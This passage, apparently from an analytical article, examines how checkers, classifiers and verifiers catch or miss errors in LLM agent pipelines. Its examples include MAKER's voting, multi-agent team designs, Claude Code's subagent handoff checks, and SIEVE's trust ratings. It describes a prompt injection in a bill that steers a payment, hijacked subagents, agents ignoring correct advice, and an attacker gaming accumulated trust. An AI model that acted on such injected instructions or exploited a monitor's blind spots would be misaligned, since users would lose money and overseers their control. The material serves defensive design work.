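where c is the share of errors the checker catches, r is the share of caught errors the agent corrects, f is the false-block rate, and g is the share of false blocks from which the agent recovers. The table uses ε = 1% and n = 100.

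| Checker and agent | Runs that finish without an error |
|---|---|
| No checker | 37% |
| Checker catches 90%, agent corrects them all, no false blocks | 90% |
| Checker catches only 50% | 61% |
| Checker catches 90%, agent corrects half of them | 58% |
| Checker catches 90% but also stops 1% of correct steps, which ends the task | 33% |
| Same, but the agent recovers from half of the false blocks | 55% |
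| Same, and the agent corrects only half of the caught errors | 35% |

A checker with a 1% false-block rate can do more harm than good if the agent cannot recover from a block. Agents in OpenAI's Codex recover from more than half of denials, while those in the complex retail tasks of *The Verifier Tax* recover from almost none.

An agent can receive correct advice and still not fix its error. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model. In the failed runs it analyzes, the most common problems were agents ignoring another agent's input and incorrect verification. Ignored input was a substantial problem on software tasks when something other than the agent decided when to consult the advisor, but much less of a problem on another benchmark.

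The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but the agent misunderstands one task in ten, gets 10% of the steps wrong on those tasks, and makes no errors on the rest. Without a checker, 90% of runs finish without an error, and the checker raises this only to 94%. The real gain would probably be even smaller, because a checker that reads the same confusing request may misunderstand it in the same way.

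### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested whether checking every step can keep a very long task free of errors. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

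Their system, MAKER, makes a new set of model calls for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and passes only that answer on. If a single call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer, the vote is right with probability

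1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ].

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with the small model GPT-4.1 mini, and MAKER completed every move correctly.

Voting works only if repeated calls make different mistakes. Steps that produced very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to get two wrong votes in a row. MAKER discards such answers instead of trying to repair them, which reduced these double errors. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

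The formula for MAKER's cost also shows why it votes so often. If the system votes only once every m steps, two answers agree only when all m steps match. The expected number of model steps is then roughly proportional to

s · k / [pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)],

where s is the length of the task. With a 1% error rate and the same k, voting every 10 steps costs about 9% more than voting at every step. Voting every 100 steps costs 2.7 times as much, and every 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as much. This applies to voting on whole sequences. A checker that inspects finished work could cost much less, because it would not have to reproduce the same sequence.

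The puzzle suits this method unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance, every position contains all the information needed for the next move, and the correct answer is usually the most common one. An agent reading a bill may have none of these advantages. If a line injected into the bill makes the model choose the attacker's account in 60% of calls, taking more votes makes the wrong payment more likely.

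### How errors spread in teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing agents on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software engineering. It tested 260 configurations, using up to nine models from three companies. In the independent design, several agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator divides up the work and cross-checks the results. In the decentralized design, agents debate one another. The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with direct contact between agents.

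| Design | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is weaker evidence for central checks than it looks. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record, so 17.2 does not mean that the independent design failed 17 times as often as one agent. Based on the average success rates in the table, the independent design failed about 1.18 times as often as one agent, and the centralized design about 1.01 times as often. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance on its own once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors, such as efficiency.

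The figures for factual errors are more useful. Designs in which agents or an orchestrator cross-checked the work reduced these errors by 22.7% on average, while the independent design increased them by 4.6%. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, because structured numbers are easier to verify. The benefit is real but much smaller than the amplification figures suggest. The designs also divide the work differently, so checking may not account for the whole reduction.

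Cross-checking helped with some kinds of error more than others. A single agent left out necessary context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the centralized design. But the hybrid design had more numerical errors than a single agent, because rounding errors spread between agents. It also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments (12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the centralized design).

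Whether a team beats a single agent depends mostly on the task. The centralized design raised the average score in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, but lowered the average in a Minecraft planning task from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one planning example, the orchestrator assigned separate agents to look up a recipe and check the inventory, although a single agent could have done the whole job in three turns. The systems had equal computing budgets, so coordination left less computing for the task itself.

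### Why verifiers miss errors

Some teams of agents include a verifier that checks the wrong thing. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for building such teams and sorted their failures into 14 types, including missing, incomplete and incorrect verification. One framework, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as programmers and reviewers. Its reviewers could accept a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall objective raised ChatDev's task success by 15.6 percentage points with the same underlying model.

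Researchers have since used the same classification to describe other cases. In one forecasting test in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another test, agents criticized one another's forecasts, and the group abandoned a minority view that was correct. Review can therefore remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. These individual cases illustrate how such failures happen, but not how common they are.

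*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose members do not share their working context. The verification failures it lists include acting on another agent's unchecked confirmation and "detection without consequence". Both matter when counting a system's checks, because two agents that repeat the same unverified claim amount to one source, and a detected error still spreads if nobody acts on the warning.

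### Checking work as it changes hands

Claude Code's auto mode adds checks when the main agent delegates part of a task to subagents, which report back to it. Each subagent's actions go through the usual checks, but Anthropic found these were not enough because delegation changes what looks like the user's request.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier uses the user's messages to judge whether an action is authorized. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of those messages. Suppose a user asks to "clean up old branches", and the main agent tells a subagent to delete a list of branches on the shared server. A classifier given only the subagent's conversation would find an explicit request to delete them. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before delegation, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's messages and block it.

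A second check runs when the subagent finishes, because the subagent could have read a prompt injection while working even if its original instruction was harmless. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did and, if it finds a problem, adds a warning to the results before the main agent reads them. Keeping the results preserves useful work, but leaves the main agent to decide how seriously to take the warning. The check also comes too late to prevent anything the subagent has already done, such as sending an email.

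The return check is better suited to detecting hijacking than honest mistakes. A subagent may misread a customer number without doing anything suspicious, so a review of its actions would miss the error. Anthropic's published error rates do not show how well either handoff check works.

*Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules, applied by code, that test whether a handoff contains all the required fields and whether names and other details remain consistent from one handoff to the next. These rules could detect a customer number that changed between two agents, but they would miss one that the first agent misread from the bill, because every later handoff would repeat the same wrong number. To catch that error, a checker would have to compare the number with the original document or the company's records.

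The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, treats cascading failures as a separate category of risk. It recommends validating outputs before they pass to other agents and having people review high-risk ones. It also recommends separating planning from execution with an independent policy check. To limit the damage from errors that get past the checks, it recommends quotas and circuit breakers, which stop a process when something goes wrong.

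### When a wrong approval persists

Some checkers store their verdicts, as VIGIL does with approved paths, which saves time but lets one mistake affect many later decisions. Suppose the same dangerous path comes up in 20 tasks, and the verifier wrongly approves it 10% of the time. If the verifier checks the path afresh in each task and its errors are independent, it will approve the path twice on average. But if the first approval lets the path skip all later checks, the average rises to about 12.

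That is a worst case, because VIGIL may still do some checking on stored paths. A model that sees nearly identical input might also repeat its mistake without any stored approval. Lin and colleagues measured how much work the memory saves, but not what happens after a wrong approval.

SIEVE adds an unplanned action to its plan, the Intent Graph, if its reviewing model or the user approves the action. It then shows the agent the updated graph. Outside text cannot edit the graph directly, but it can persuade the reviewer to approve an action that SIEVE then adds. A wrongly approved action could then look like part of the plan, and later actions could rely on its results.

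Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentDojo with and without these updates. Attack success was 0.72% with updates and 0.63% without, a difference of about one attack. Utility under attack was 86.47% with updates and 84.19% without. The updates seem to help slightly and do little harm in short tasks. But AgentDojo starts afresh for each task, so these results don't measure what a wrong approval would do over weeks of use.

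Past approvals could also raise the trust rating that a deployed SIEVE gives a source. For example, a payment might score 0.71 before SIEVE adds the part for its source. If the source has a trust rating of 0.5, the total is 0.76 and SIEVE prompts the user. If earlier approvals have raised the rating to 0.9, the total is 0.80 and SIEVE approves the payment automatically. An attacker could exploit this by supplying accurate information for a while and then requesting a payment.

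Wrong refusals can persist too. SIEVE's reviewing model is instructed to consider any previous block. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to succeed by asking again, but it could also make a mistaken block harder to reverse.

A safer memory would store the evidence and conditions behind each approval, and the checker would check them again before reusing the approval. The memory would also record which later decisions relied on the approval, so that the system could find and review them if someone discovered that the approval was wrong. Undoing only the approved action would leave its consequences in other agents' notes and in the checker's own memory.

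### Every step, every handoff or only the end?

The best place for a check depends partly on how much work an agent must repeat when the check finds an error. In the earlier example of a 100-step task with a 1% error rate, suppose the checker detects 90% of flawed work, however much it examines at once, and never blocks correct work. When it finds an error, the agent goes back to the last checkpoint and tries again, and the checker examines the new attempt.

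| When the checker runs | Tasks that end without an error | Average steps taken | Average checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 90% | 101 | 101 |
| After every 10 steps, as at a handoff | 90% | 109 | 11 |
| Only at the end | 85% | 233 | 2.3 |

Under these assumptions, checking at handoffs is nearly as reliable as checking every step, with about a ninth as many checks. Checking only at the end is less reliable and more than doubles the work, because most attempts contain an error somewhere and the agent has to start over.

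Frequent checks also cause more false blocks. At a false-block rate of 1% per check, 63% of runs with 100 checks would have at least one, compared with about 10% of runs with ten checks. But a checker may miss more errors when it examines 100 steps at once, in which case frequent checks would have a larger advantage than the table shows.

The table also assumes that the agent can repeat its work without consequences. That isn't true of payments and emails, so they need a check just before they are sent, wherever the other checks are. That check should cover both the action and the information behind it. In the example of the wrong customer number, the last good chance to prevent the mistaken payment is just before the second agent sends it, and the checker needs the original bill to notice the error.

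Fast code checks can run at every step. A slower reviewing model is more useful at handoffs, where one agent's conclusions become another's starting point, and before actions that are hard to undo. ChatDev's chess program shows why a final check against the user's goal is still necessary. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole system, because components that each work as designed can still cause a failure together. Google's example of eight small refunds, each within the limit, is a simple case. A check on the total has to run before each refund, because the money is gone by the end of the task.
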